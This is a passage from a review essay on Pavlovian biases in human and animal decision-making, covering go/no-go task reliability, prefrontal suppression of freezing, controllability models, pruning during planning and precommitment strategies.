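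Emotion seems to matter less when it is not part of the cue. Vahedi and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that found no change in the bias, one with emotional pictures in the background and one with videos that put people in a good or bad mood.

Gains and losses don't always have opposite effects on action. *Effects of reward and punishment on the interaction between going and stopping* tested people who sometimes had to stop one response and switch to another. Reward and punishment affected their performance in much the same way, and a Bayesian analysis supported the conclusion that their effects did not differ. No cue at the start of each trial linked a particular action with a gain or loss, which may be why the bias did not appear.

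### Age

Findings on the effect of age are inconsistent. Scholz and colleagues tested people aged 12 to 42 and found that the response bias increased with age (correlation 0.23) but the learning bias did not. Adolescents also chose more randomly, which could hide a bias, but this did not explain the increase.

An earlier study that Vahedi and colleagues cite also found a weaker bias in adolescents than in children and young adults. Of the studies that looked at later life, one found that the bias decreases in older adults and another found no change with age. Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025) summarize the literature differently in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, describing a fall in the bias from childhood to young adulthood followed by a rise in old age.

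### Does a person keep the same bias?

Researchers need to know whether a person's bias lasts before they ask whether biased people are more anxious or impulsive than others. *Interindividual differences in Pavlovian influence on learning are consistent* reports a test of 114 people who did the task twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between their two scores was 0.53 for no-go to avoid losing, 0.44 for go to avoid losing, 0.24 for no-go to win and 0.20 for go to win. All four were statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.24 means that the first score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the second.

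The model's estimate of the bias has been even less stable. Zorowitz and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.25 over two weeks in one study and 0.10 over 6 to 18 months in another. So they redesigned the task as a game in which damaged robots travel along a conveyor belt into a scanner. The player presses the space bar to repair a robot, and has to learn which robots to repair and which to leave alone. A colored light shows whether the player stands to win points or lose them.

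Their first experiment kept the usual structure, with eight robots that each appeared 30 times. The 103 participants chose correctly on 85% of trials on the first day. When they played again 3, 14 and 28 days later, they were nearly perfect, and their bias had fallen by at least half. Some reported a possible shortcut. Every robot that needed repair had a counterpart that didn't, so a player who identified one could work out the other.

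In the second experiment, 110 people saw 24 robots, each only 8 to 12 times, and could not count on finding such pairs. They made more mistakes than people in the first experiment, and their bias remained larger.

| Correlation between sessions | First version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to press for rewards | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Tendency to press or hold back when facing losses | 0.47 | 0.69 |

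These figures are not directly comparable with the lower ones from earlier studies, because Zorowitz and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates each person's bias partly from everyone else's data, which reduces measurement error and tends to raise the correlation. But they used the same method for both versions, so the improvement between them probably comes from the new design. They also excluded about 30% of the people who started each experiment, many of them for performing at chance in the easiest condition. The task may work less well for patients or children, who could find it too difficult.

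### Use in psychiatry

The older task's low reliability makes the clinical findings hard to interpret. Zorowitz and colleagues list studies that found a larger bias in people with trauma or a first episode of psychosis, and a smaller one in people with schizophrenia. For depression, they cite a study that found a weaker bias, while Vahedi and colleagues cite one that found a stronger bias and another that found no difference. When scores change this much from one session to the next, studies could easily disagree even if the bias were really connected with depression.

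Researchers continue to use the task with patients. *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior* (2026) uses an eight-cue version to study obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Protocol for a randomized trial* (Ding, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project that includes the robot task. The researchers plan to recruit at least 1,500 American adults, nearly all with symptoms of depression, and randomly assign each to one of two online self-help programs. One helps people schedule enjoyable activities, and the other helps them recognize and challenge negative thoughts.

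Participants do the robot task and several others before treatment begins. The researchers will then look for measures that predict who improves and which program suits each person. They will develop their predictions with two-thirds of the participants and test them on the remaining third, whose data they will not have examined. This should guard against the chance findings that small clinical studies often produce. Enrollment began in January 2024, and the protocol reports no results. Even if the predictions succeed, the bias will be only one of many measures, and Ding and colleagues' stated hypotheses are about learning, reward and effort in general.

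### Could the bias be a sensible guess?

Outside the laboratory, people usually have to act to get a reward and can avoid many dangers by keeping still, so they might reasonably start with this assumption when they meet a new cue. Guitart-Masip and colleagues describe the Pavlovian bias as this kind of prior knowledge. Swart and colleagues explain biased learning similarly. People may credit their actions for rewards because actions often cause them, and may not blame inaction for a loss because inaction is usually safe.

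This explanation fits the bias that people show on the first trial, before they have had any feedback. It also fits slow learning, because if feedback is misleading on one trial in five, a person who expects waiting to be safe can reasonably treat a few losses as bad luck.

Some of the bias does not seem to weaken as evidence against it accumulates, though, as an ordinary belief should. In the 2012 study, a constant go bias fitted people's choices better than an initial preference for pressing that experience could erase. Burghoorn and colleagues found no significant change in the effect of immediate rewards over 200 trials. Swart and colleagues found that the response bias influenced choices less later in the session, but their model produced this decline with a constant π, because people's growing knowledge of the right action outweighed the bias.

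A mistaken belief about which action works best also can't easily explain why people who know the right answer still press more slowly to avoid a loss. And it doesn't explain why the threat of a shock changes their responses when nothing they do affects the shock. These results fit a built-in response better, although a person might assume from experience that caution is wise whenever danger is near.

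The two explanations are compatible if evolution supplied the guess and experience can revise only part of it. To test how much, an experimenter could train people on a long series of win cues for which holding back is usually correct, then show them a new win cue. If the bias is a belief about which actions work best, they should press less at the new cue than people who had the opposite training. After similar training with both win and loss cues, any remaining difference in pressing between new win cues and new loss cues would measure the hardwired part better than the usual task does.

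## When does the brain hold a hardwired response in check?

Some people learn to wait for a reward or to act when threatened, while others doing the same task never do. This may be because the brain suppresses Pavlovian responses better in some individuals and situations than in others. The most direct evidence comes from rats that have to move to avoid a shock but tend to freeze.

In 1970 the psychologist Robert Bolles argued that animals readily learn to avoid danger only when the response required is close to one of their innate defenses. A rat should therefore learn quickly to run from a place where it gets shocked, and slowly, if at all, to press a lever that prevents the shock. On this view, avoidance can be hard to learn because the animal is already responding to the danger in another way.

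### Freezing when the animal needs to move

In an active avoidance task, an animal can prevent a shock by moving, usually to the other side of the chamber. According to *Infralimbic parvalbumin neural activity facilitates cued threat avoidance* (2025), mice at first freeze when they hear the tone that signals shock, and only gradually learn to cross. *A Window on the Study of Aversive Instrumental Learning* describes some rats as poor performers, which kept freezing and avoided few shocks over eight training sessions. Good performers made up 66% of the Sprague-Dawley strain and 35% of the Wistar strain.

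A rat that freezes when it could avoid a shock by crossing to another compartment may not know that crossing works, or it may know this and be unable to act on it. Choi, Cain and LeDoux (2010) and Lázaro-Muñoz and colleagues (2010) investigated this by damaging the central nucleus of the amygdala, which freezing depends on. According to *The amygdala*, a review, some of the rats spent much of the test frozen, and the damage allowed them to cross. The damage is unlikely to have taught them that crossing works, so they had probably learned it already, and freezing had prevented them from doing it.

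This evidence is causal, because the experimenters damaged the brain and the behavior changed. But the review suggests that, besides stopping freezing, the damage might make the shock less motivating in general. The damage doesn't remove all response to threat, since *Lateral and Basal Amygdala Account for Opposite Behavioral Responses* found that nine rats with central amygdala damage still moved away from a cue for shock.

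The central amygdala also does more than produce freezing. Campese and colleagues found that damaging it stopped a shock cue from increasing avoidance. Kim, Farb and colleagues (2022), in *General and Specific Aversive Modulation of Active Avoidance Require Central Amygdala*, reached the same conclusion from three further studies. So the same damage could help a rat that freezes too much but hinder one that avoids better when frightened.

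Freezing can interfere with lever pressing too. In *Phasic dopamine release in the rat nucleus accumbens predicts approach and avoidance*, rats could press a lever to get a reward on some trials and to prevent a shock on others. In nine sessions from five rats, the cue for shock made the rats press less than they did on neutral trials, even though pressing would have prevented the shock.

### Prefrontal control of freezing

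If freezing gets in the way of avoidance, successful avoiders need a way to suppress it. The infralimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex in rodents, is a plausible source because it connects to the central amygdala directly and through other regions. *Heterogeneity in signaled active avoidance learning* reports that when Moscarello and LeDoux (2013) damaged the infralimbic cortex in rats, the rats became worse at avoiding shocks, froze more, and had more activity in the central amygdala. The simplest explanation is that the infralimbic cortex normally inhibits the central amygdala, which allows the rat to move.

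Recordings from healthy rats fit this explanation. Giustino, Fitzgerald and Maren (2016), in *Fear Expression Suppresses Medial Prefrontal Cortical Firing in Rats*, found that heavy freezing after shocks accompanied a lasting drop in prefrontal firing, especially in the infralimbic cortex. The recordings can't establish the explanation, because the drop might cause the freezing or result from it. If fear reduces firing in the region that restrains freezing, as their title suggests, this restraint would be weakest when the animal is most afraid.

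Other results are harder to reconcile with it. In *ITI-Signals and Prelimbic Cortex Facilitate Avoidance Acquisition and Reduce Avoidance Latencies*, 15 rats with infralimbic damage learned to press a lever to avoid shock, as did 11 rats with damage to the neighboring prelimbic cortex. Eight rats with damage to both regions also learned, though more slowly than the 16 undamaged rats. All the rats came from one strain, and lever pressing may depend on different circuits from shuttling. But the result shows that rats don't always need the infralimbic cortex to learn avoidance, and that with 12 sessions of practice they can learn an avoidance response quite unlike their innate defenses.

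Suppressing freezing may not be enough for a rat to avoid a shock. In *Active avoidance requires inhibitory signaling in the rodent prelimbic prefrontal cortex*, rats avoided shock by stepping onto a platform. Inactivating the prelimbic cortex made them worse at this without changing how much they froze, so a rat that fails to avoid a shock may have trouble producing the right action.

### Midfrontal theta in people

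Most of the human evidence comes from recordings, because experimenters can't damage the brains of healthy volunteers. Cavanagh and colleagues (2013) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 34 adults during a go/no-go task. They focused on theta activity (four to eight cycles per second) over the middle of the frontal cortex. Theta there increases in other tasks where people have to override a habitual or impulsive response.

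Cavanagh and colleagues found that on conflict trials, where people had to wait to win or press to avoid a loss, stronger theta was associated with a weaker Pavlovian influence on choice. *Frontal network dynamics reflect neurocomputational mechanisms for reducing maladaptive biases* (Swart, Frank and colleagues, 2018) found a similar link in 34 people who had a choice of two keys. When people responded correctly on conflict trials, theta increased between 450 and 650 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The average key press came at 753 milliseconds, so the increase was early enough to have affected it.

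Because the task had two keys, Swart and colleagues could test whether theta was related to the Pavlovian response or to the bias in learning. Theta was associated with a weaker Pavlovian response, and they found much less evidence that it changed the bias in learning. Choices were also easier to predict from how closely the midfrontal rhythm matched rhythms over the motor cortex and the side of the frontal cortex. They suggest that the midfrontal cortex detects the conflict and other regions then restrain the response. However, these signals added little to the model's predictions, which explained 39.8% of the variation in choices without them, 40.5% with midfrontal theta, and 40.8% with the link to the motor cortex.

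A later experiment by members of the same group did not find the same signal. Algermissen, Swart and colleagues (2021), in *Striatal BOLD and midfrontal theta power express motivation for action*, recorded scalp activity from 36 people inside a brain scanner. Conflict produced a response over the midfrontal cortex, but it came at 175 to 325 milliseconds and was mostly in the faster alpha rhythm. Theta kept building until people pressed a key and was stronger when they pressed than when they waited. Theta may therefore reflect growing readiness to act as well as, or instead of, an effort to suppress a bias.

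The scans did not show the expected suppression either. The striatum responded mainly to whether people pressed. Algermissen and colleagues had predicted that it would respond to the promise of reward, and that this response would weaken when people overcame the bias. An earlier scanning study that Guitart-Masip and colleagues review found a different sign of control. When people had to withhold a press, those who had learned all four conditions had more activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in stopping movements, but the others did not.

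### The effort of acting against a threat

Holding back to get a reward and acting despite a threat both mean overcoming a Pavlovian response, but they may require different kinds of effort. *Pupil dilation reflects effortful action invigoration in overcoming aversive Pavlovian biases* (Algermissen and den Ouden, 2024) measured the pupils of 35 people during a go/no-go task. Pupils widen both during demanding mental work and when people prepare to move.

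The experiment began as a test of a different idea, that the Pavlovian system takes over, like an emergency brake, when a person is highly aroused. Before each picture, an angry or neutral face appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for participants to recognize. The angry face did not affect choices, reaction times or pupils. It probably did not arouse anyone, so the experiment could not test the idea.

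Algermissen and den Ouden then examined how the task itself affected pupil size. If pupil size reflects the mental effort of resolving a conflict, pupils should widen both when a person presses to avoid a loss and when a person waits to win. If it reflects the effort of acting, they should widen more for pressing than for waiting, and most of all for pressing in response to a loss cue. Algermissen and den Ouden concluded that pupil size reflected the effort of acting.

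On this interpretation, people overcome a threat partly by putting more effort into the action, much as the rats on the platform task needed more than just not freezing. The interpretation would not explain how people keep still for a reward. The analysis was also exploratory, and a wider pupil shows only that effort accompanied the action, not that it made the action possible.

### When actions seem to make no difference

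These studies describe how the brain might suppress a Pavlovian response, but not what determines when it does so. One influential answer is that it depends on whether the animal has control over what happens to it. Animals that have received shocks they could not prevent often fail to escape later shocks, even when they can, which psychologists call learned helplessness. Steven Maier and Martin Seligman, who discovered the effect in the 1960s, have since revised their explanation. In the new version, summarized in *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control* (Sedlinská, Bolte and colleagues, 2023), passivity is an innate response to threat rather than a learned one, and the prefrontal cortex suppresses it once the animals find that their actions work.

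Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, turned a similar idea into a mathematical model in which the brain predicts reward in two ways. The Pavlovian predictor learns only the chance of reward for each picture, called V, while the instrumental predictor learns the chance of reward for each action, called Q. The instrumental predictor can represent everything the Pavlovian one can and more, but it has fewer trials from which to learn each number, so chance outcomes distort its estimates more easily.

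The brain should therefore rely on whichever predictor has been more accurate. In the model, the Pavlovian weight ω is the probability that actions make no difference. After each trial, the odds in favor of the Pavlovian predictor change according to how likely each predictor considered the result:

new odds = old odds × (Pavlovian probability of the result / instrumental probability of the result)

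ω = odds / (1 + odds)

Suppose ω starts at 0.5 (even odds). The Pavlovian predictor gives a picture a 50% chance of reward, the instrumental predictor gives pressing a 75% chance, and the person presses.

| Result of pressing | Pavlovian probability | Instrumental probability | New ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 50% | 75% | 0.40 |
| No reward | 50% | 25% | 0.67 |

If pressing earns a reward 75% of the time, 20 presses will typically produce 15 rewards. If the two predictions are held constant, ω then falls to about 0.07. But if pressing makes no difference, and the instrumental predictor reached 75% only because of a lucky streak, 20 presses will typically produce 10 rewards, and ω rises to about 0.95. In the full model, the instrumental prediction would fall during those presses, so ω would rise less.

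The score for pressing is (1 − ω)Q(go) + ωV, and the score for waiting is (1 − ω)Q(no-go). Suppose that, for one picture, waiting earns a reward 75% of the time and pressing 25%. If the person has tried both equally often, V is 0.5, and pressing scores higher whenever ω is above 0.5. As the person waits more often and earns more, V approaches 0.75, and that threshold falls toward 0.4. Here again, success at waiting strengthens the urge to press, but in this model it can also provide evidence that actions matter, which lowers ω.

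### Testing the controllability account

Dorfman and Gershman tested the model online with three colored squares. When one square appeared, pressing a key usually earned a reward, and when another appeared, waiting usually did. These two squares worked the same way for everyone. For the third square, pressing earned a reward 80% of the time in the high-control version, while in the low-control version people had a 50% chance of a reward whether they pressed or waited. Since ω reflects a belief about the whole task, an uncontrollable third square should strengthen the bias towards pressing for the other two.

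The predicted effect appeared in both experiments. The first tested each person in only one version and analyzed 185 people, while the second tested 129 people in both versions. The effects were small, at 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations, and each only just reached statistical significance. Greater reward for pressing in the low-control version can't explain the result, because pressing was better rewarded in the high-control version. A model that updated ω after every trial also fitted people's choices better than one with a constant ω.

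The bias shrank as the experiments went on, as the model predicts, though a constant Pavlovian influence can produce the same decline. The task had no losses, so the experiments did not show whether a lack of control strengthens the urge to hold back from a threat. The uncontrollable square was also less predictable. Csifcsák, Bjørkøy and colleagues (2021), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making*, point out that most experiments on control, including their own, have this problem. Mahajan and colleagues simulated agents that set the Pavlovian weight directly from uncertainty about outcomes.

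Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021), in *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, looked for brain signals that reflect the changing weight, ω. They applied the model to Cavanagh's recordings and to scans of 30 people from the 2012 go/no-go study. The version with a changing ω again fitted best. Theta was weaker when the model estimated a higher ω, which is expected if theta reflects a need for control and control is worthwhile only when actions matter. The inferior frontal gyrus responded more to pictures that called for waiting, but only when ω was high and people had a strong urge to press.

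Unexpectedly, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing outcomes, rose with ω, although most earlier studies had found more activity there when people had more control. The scans did not cover the region that probably generates midfrontal theta. The theta result only just reached significance, and all of these results are correlations between brain activity and a number estimated from people's choices.

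### Taking control away and stimulating the brain

In a more direct test in 2020, Csifcsák and colleagues took control away from some participants by giving them the wins and losses that other people had earned, regardless of what they themselves did. According to the later paper, losing control strengthened the Pavlovian bias. Theta was associated with a weaker bias in the people who kept control but not in those who lost it, though Gershman and colleagues note that a direct comparison of the two groups gave only weak evidence of a difference.

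The 2021 experiment added brain stimulation to test whether prefrontal activity reduces the bias. Csifcsák and colleagues randomly assigned 103 people to four groups. In the first of two blocks, two groups had control over their outcomes and two did not. In each pair, one group received a weak current over the medial prefrontal cortex and the other received a sham treatment. In the second block, everyone had control and nobody received stimulation.

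People who had received real stimulation without control improved most when control returned. The evidence on the Pavlovian bias was weaker. The main planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups. The bias was lower in people who had stimulation without control than in people who had control and sham treatment, but those groups differed in both control and stimulation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stimulation. Results from an exploratory model suggested that stimulation helped specifically when people lacked control, but they were also consistent with no effect.

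Two years later, Sedlinská and colleagues used the same electrode positions and got nearly the opposite result. Their 57 participants could control the outcomes in the first and third blocks, but in the second, each outcome was random, with even odds. The Pavlovian bias of people given sham stimulation fell during the random block and fell further afterwards. Real stimulation counteracted this fall, so people who received it had a stronger bias, but it did not change theta.

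Sedlinská and colleagues suggest that awareness explains the discrepancy. Their participants noticed that they had lost control, while those in the 2021 study rated their control about the same whether they had it or not. But that awareness makes the result harder to reconcile with the controllability account, which predicts a stronger Pavlovian influence when people believe their actions make no difference. The account could still hold if people recognized the random block as temporary and didn't let it change their beliefs about the task as a whole.

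Stimulating a different region produced a more selective effect. Kim, Hur and colleagues (*Causal role of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, 2023) stimulated participants' right frontal cortex for 20 minutes on three consecutive days. Participants then did a go/no-go task in which they could win money or receive an electric shock. The 17 people who had real stimulation showed less bias in response to threats of shock than the 14 who had sham treatment, but the same was not true of their response to rewards. They also chose less randomly, so the stimulation may have affected more than the Pavlovian response.

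Like the rat lesions, these experiments manipulate the brain, but a current applied to the scalp spreads widely and its effect on the cells below is uncertain. Sedlinská and colleagues cite a study in which the drug tolcapone, which slows the breakdown of dopamine in the cortex, reduced the Pavlovian bias overall. Vahedi and colleagues describe an experiment in which training with a game-like version of the task also reduced the bias, though they think the game may have helped partly by making people more alert.

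### Is holding back worth the cost?

In the controllability account, the choice between systems depends on which one predicts better. *Deciding How To Decide* (Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, 2015) focuses instead on the mental resources that control uses. Its example is a person paid to keep a hand in icy water. The urge to withdraw the hand is automatic, and resisting it takes attention that the person could use for something else.

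On this account, the brain should override an automatic response only when the expected improvement is worth more than the other uses of those mental resources. Working this out exactly could take more effort than it saves, so Boureau and colleagues propose a shortcut:

net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

Controllability is how much better the best action is than a typical one. The average reward represents what the person could otherwise earn in the same time. If choosing carefully raises the chance of winning $1 from 50% to 75%, it adds 25 cents on average. That is worthwhile if the person could otherwise earn 10 cents with the same time and attention, but not if they could earn 40 cents.

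There is good evidence that people weigh mental effort in this way. Boureau and colleagues cite studies in which people were more willing to do demanding mental work when it paid more, and divided their time between hard paid tasks and easy unpaid ones much as economists would predict. These studies did not measure Pavlovian responses, so applying the idea to those responses is an extrapolation.

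Both accounts predict a stronger Pavlovian influence when actions matter less, and researchers have tested this prediction most. The accounts make different predictions about the effects of other changes, assuming that people have already learned the task.

| Change | Controllability account | Cost-benefit account |
|---|---|---|
| Actions make less difference | Stronger Pavlovian influence | Stronger Pavlovian influence |
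| A second task occupies attention | No change in ω | Stronger Pavlovian influence |
| Better rewards are available elsewhere | No change in ω | Stronger Pavlovian influence |
| The correct response earns more | No change in ω | Weaker Pavlovian influence |

Existing experiments can't easily distinguish the two accounts because they often changed reward and control over outcomes together. Dorfman and Gershman's high-control version offered more control and more reward. On the cost-benefit account, the extra reward should have weakened suppression of the hardwired response and the extra control should have strengthened it, so the weaker bias they found implies only that the extra control had the larger effect. Sedlinská's random block reduced both control and winnings. The cost-benefit account could explain the weaker bias there if the drop in winnings mattered more, but the formula is too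 rough to predict this.

A better test would keep the two go/no-go pictures and the effect of each action the same, and vary only how much people earn from unrelated trials in between. If the bias grew when those trials paid more, the cost of control would be the more likely explanation.

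## Can planning get around a hardwired response?

An animal that plans can foresee what it will lose through its Pavlovian responses. A pigeon on the omission schedule, for example, might work out that pecking leads to no food and waiting leads to food. Dayan and colleagues suggest that this foresight may make such responses easier to eliminate when behavior is goal-directed. Habits help less, because the Pavlovian tendency competes directly with their stored values.

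If they are right, Pavlovian responses should interfere more as practice turns an action into a habit. They suspect this happened to the Brelands' animals, and they proposed testing the prediction by damaging brain regions that favor one kind of control over the other.

### Do cues affect habits more than plans?

The closest experiment so far seems to be one on transfer. Wiltgen, Sinclair and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice*, trained 23 mice to press two levers for two kinds of food pellet. For one group, every press had the same chance of producing a pellet, and that chance fell to one in 20 by the end of training. For the other, a pellet became available about once a minute on average, so pressing faster earned little extra. The second schedule tends to produce habits, and did so here. After an hour of eating one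 kind of pellet freely, mice in the first group pressed less on the lever that earned it, while mice in the second group did not clearly favor either lever.

The researchers then took the levers away and paired two sounds with the pellets for eight days. In a test without food, the sounds made the habitual mice press more but had no effect on the goal-directed mice. After eight more days of pairings, the sounds increased pressing in both groups, but more in the habitual group.

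This fits the conjecture but tests only part of it. As in most transfer experiments, following the cue had almost no downside for the mice, so the result doesn't show that a goal-directed mouse could suppress a Pavlovian response that made it lose food. The goal-directed mice also responded to the cues, but only after more pairings.

*Changes in the Influence of Alcohol-Paired Stimuli on Alcohol Seeking* reports a similar pattern. A cue for sugar solution increased lever pressing more in animals that had worked for the solution for eight weeks than in animals that had worked for two. Long practice often produces habits, but it may change other things too. Transfer can also occur in a system that plans. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (2021) describes a planning model in which a cue for a reward biases choice towards the action that earns that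 reward, even though the cue doesn't affect whether the action will work.

Knowing a better route doesn't always help an animal take it. Köhler's dog got stuck at the wire when food was just beyond it. According to Dayan and colleagues, chimpanzees apparently did not get stuck this way.

Planning is a series of mental steps, such as picking a possible action, imagining its result and deciding whether to look further ahead. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) points out that Pavlovian biases might affect these steps as well. That would be a deeper problem, because the planner would be using a biased process to correct for bias.

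### When a loss cuts a plan short

Planning several moves ahead quickly becomes too much work. With two options at each step, there are 8 possible sequences of three moves and 256 of eight. People therefore have to ignore some sequences, which researchers call pruning the decision tree. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) found in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* that people tend to stop thinking about a sequence as soon as it reaches a large loss.

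The 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. At each box, they chose between two keys, each leading to a different box. They practiced until they could reliably reach a chosen box in a set number of moves. After that, some moves won 140 pence or 20 pence, some lost 20 pence, and some caused a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the volunteer's group. In each round, the volunteers learned how many moves they had to make, from two to eight, and tried to finish with as much money as possible.

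A person starting from one of the boxes would lose at least 20 pence over three moves if they avoided the large loss. Another route began with the large loss, followed by a loss of 20 pence and a gain of 140. For the group whose large loss was 140 pence, this route also ended 20 pence down, so ignoring it cost them nothing. It ended 20 pence up for the group with a 100-pence loss and 50 pence up for the group with a 70-pence loss. People in these two groups who didn't consider the moves after the large loss missed out on 40 and 70 pence, respectively.

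In Huys and colleagues' model, a person estimates the value of a move as

value = immediate result + (1 − x) × value of the best continuation

Here x is the probability that the person stops looking ahead at that point and counts everything beyond it as zero. The model allows one stopping probability after a large loss and another after any other result. If the two are equal, the person just doesn't look very far ahead. If the probability is higher after a large loss, the loss itself is making the person stop.

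Suppose the probability of stopping after an ordinary result is 0.1. The model then gives these estimates, in pence, for the two routes.

| Probability of stopping after the large loss | Route through a 70p loss | Route through a 100p loss | Route around the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +25 | −5 | −18 |
| 0.4 | −6 | −36 | −18 |
| 0.6 | −28 | −58 | −18 |
| Actual result | +50 | +20 | −20 |

At 0.4, a person facing the 70-pence loss would usually accept it, while a person facing the 100-pence loss would usually go around, although both cut their plans short equally often. In the experiment, volunteers were more willing to accept the large loss in the groups where avoiding it was costly. The model reproduced this difference without any change in pruning between the groups, because a smaller loss is easier to accept, so the difference doesn't show that volunteers pruned less when pruning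 was a bad idea.

A model in which people examined every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices, and the best model, which included pruning, predicted 91%. The estimated probability of stopping partway through a sequence was higher after large losses than after other results for 14 of 15 people in the 70-pence group, 12 of 16 in the 100-pence group and 14 of 15 in the 140-pence group. The volunteers also weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but this did not account for the pruning.

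Huys and colleagues call pruning Pavlovian because a loss triggers it and because people kept doing it when it cost them money, just as pigeons keep pecking when it loses them food. The comparison is imperfect because a pigeon experiences the loss of food every time it pecks, whereas people who stop thinking ahead when they reach a loss may never notice the money beyond it. Some of the volunteers may have kept pruning because they didn't know what it cost them. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a modest reduction in pruning.

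Pruning could also be a sensible use of limited effort, since a sequence that begins badly is often not worth examining. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) applies a model of this kind to the same task, with a planner that directs its thinking to wherever more information seems most valuable. Such a planner should prune less once it learns that pruning reduces its winnings, so longer training with feedback about missed winnings could help separate the two explanations.

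The volunteers showed a second bias that is harder to explain as an efficient shortcut. One box often led to the 140-pence win on the next move. With only one move left, people could no longer reach the win, and moving to this box lost them 20 pence when another move would have gained them 20. They still moved to it about 40% of the time. Huys and colleagues explain this as attraction to a place that past rewards had made valuable, much like a sign-tracking rat's attraction to a lever.

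### Later studies of pruning

Lally and colleagues (2017), in *The Neural Basis of Aversive Pavlovian Guidance during Planning*, repeated the task with people in a brain scanner. Roiser, in *Bonsai trees in your brain*, reports that every participant planned worse when the best sequence included a large loss. Pruning was associated with activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, a region linked to depression, and this activity was distinct from general planning and valuation signals. People's tendency to prune was also related to mild anxiety and to how strongly the insula responded when they actually lost a large sum. These are correlations, so they don't show that the subgenual cingulate causes pruning.

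Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) found in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* that 30 people with depression and 31 without it pruned to about the same degree. The original study had found more pruning in healthy people with more depressive symptoms, but they found no relationship between pruning and symptoms, and no sign of the attraction to previously rewarding boxes. Once their model allowed for pruning, participants appeared to be about three times as sensitive to the large gain as to the large loss, so an exaggerated dislike of losses can't explain the pruning.

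However, Faulkner and colleagues used only the 140-pence loss, where pruning is harmless. *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* (2024) is more informative because its large loss was 70 points and its large gain 140. The model with pruning again fitted best, and people with the disorder pruned more than others. The evidence that people stop planning at large losses is therefore good, but it is less certain whether they would still do so after seeing exactly what they were missing.

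### Indirect ways of managing a response

A person who can't resist an urge in the moment may still be able to prevent it. The simplest way is to avoid the cue. Someone who knows that a bakery will tempt them can walk to work along another street. They plan this before the response begins, so the planning doesn't have to compete with it.

Avoidance can be a problem when the cue is harmless. *The Neural Basis of Avoidance Learning and Its Relation to Safety Processing* (2026) notes that persistent avoidance plays a major part in maintaining anxiety disorders. A person who never goes near dogs has no chance to discover that most are friendly.

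When people can't avoid a temptation, they can sometimes make it impossible to give in. *Restricting Temptations* (Crockett, Braams and colleagues, 2013) compared this strategy, called precommitment, with willpower. Male participants could see a mildly appealing erotic picture immediately or a more appealing one after a delay. Every trial lasted equally long, so choosing the less appealing picture saved no time. In the willpower condition, the less appealing picture remained available throughout the wait. In the precommitment condition, participants could remove that option at the start.

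Participants waited for the better picture more often when they could commit themselves, both in a first study of 58 men and in a smaller brain-scanning study. In another condition, they could choose at the start to wait but were free to change their minds. Some did, more often when the delay was longer, so choosing in advance wasn't always enough while the temptation was still available.

Crockett and colleagues also report that precommitment helped impulsive people most, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.50 between impulsivity and improvement. These figures probably overstate the relationship. The researchers measured impulsivity by how often a person gave in during the willpower condition, and they calculated improvement from a baseline that included the same choices. Anyone who did badly in that condition would therefore tend to score high on both impulsivity and improvement.

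In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, Studer, Koch and colleagues (2018) found that precommitment also works against laziness. Participants could give up a small reward that took no effort, leaving only a large reward they had to work for. They often did, and earned the large reward more often as a result.

Precommitment makes sense only for someone whose preferences will change. One common explanation for such changes is that people value a reward in proportion to its size divided by 1 plus the delay. Suppose a reward of size 1 arrives today and a reward of size 2 arrives in three days. Today their values are 1 and 2/4 (0.5), so the person takes the smaller one. Five days earlier, the values were 1/6 (0.17) and 2/9 (0.22), so the person would have preferred the larger reward and had a reason to commit to waiting for it.

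Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, attribute such reversals to several decision systems that discount the future at different rates, and note that other animals precommit too. A Pavlovian approach response would also produce reversals, because it grows stronger when a reward is within reach. *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula* (2021) partly supports this. It found that very early brain activity predicted people's choices when an immediate reward was available, and interpreted these choices as largely reflexive. But Dayan and colleagues don't think Pavlovian responses explain all impatience, because people discount the future similarly in purely hypothetical problems, where there is nothing to approach.

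A person can also change how they think about the cue instead of removing it. Young children who can earn a second marshmallow by leaving the first one alone tend to wait longer if they picture the marshmallow as a cloud. Boureau and colleagues describe waiting in this test as suppressing a Pavlovian urge to approach and eat. They add that reinterpreting an emotional situation uses the same limited mental resources as other kinds of control, and that it breaks down under stress.

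Repeated exposure takes longer but requires less effort in the moment. Fear of a cue usually fades if the cue appears many times without harm, and therapists use this to treat phobias. The fear can return later or in a different place, which suggests that people learn something new without losing the old association. A cue for reward can also lose its influence if it comes to predict something unpleasant, as Jeffs and Duka report in *Single-response appetitive Pavlovian to instrumental transfer is supressed by aversive counter-conditioning*. These methods work on learned triggers, but they would not help a pigeon on the omission schedule, because food still follows the light whenever the bird refrains from pecking.

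People can use the same connections to produce a response on purpose. Few people can salivate just by deciding to, but many can by imagining a bite of lemon. Steven Byrnes explains crying on command in a similar way. People can't directly control their tear glands, but they can choose a thought that triggers them.

### The urge to breathe

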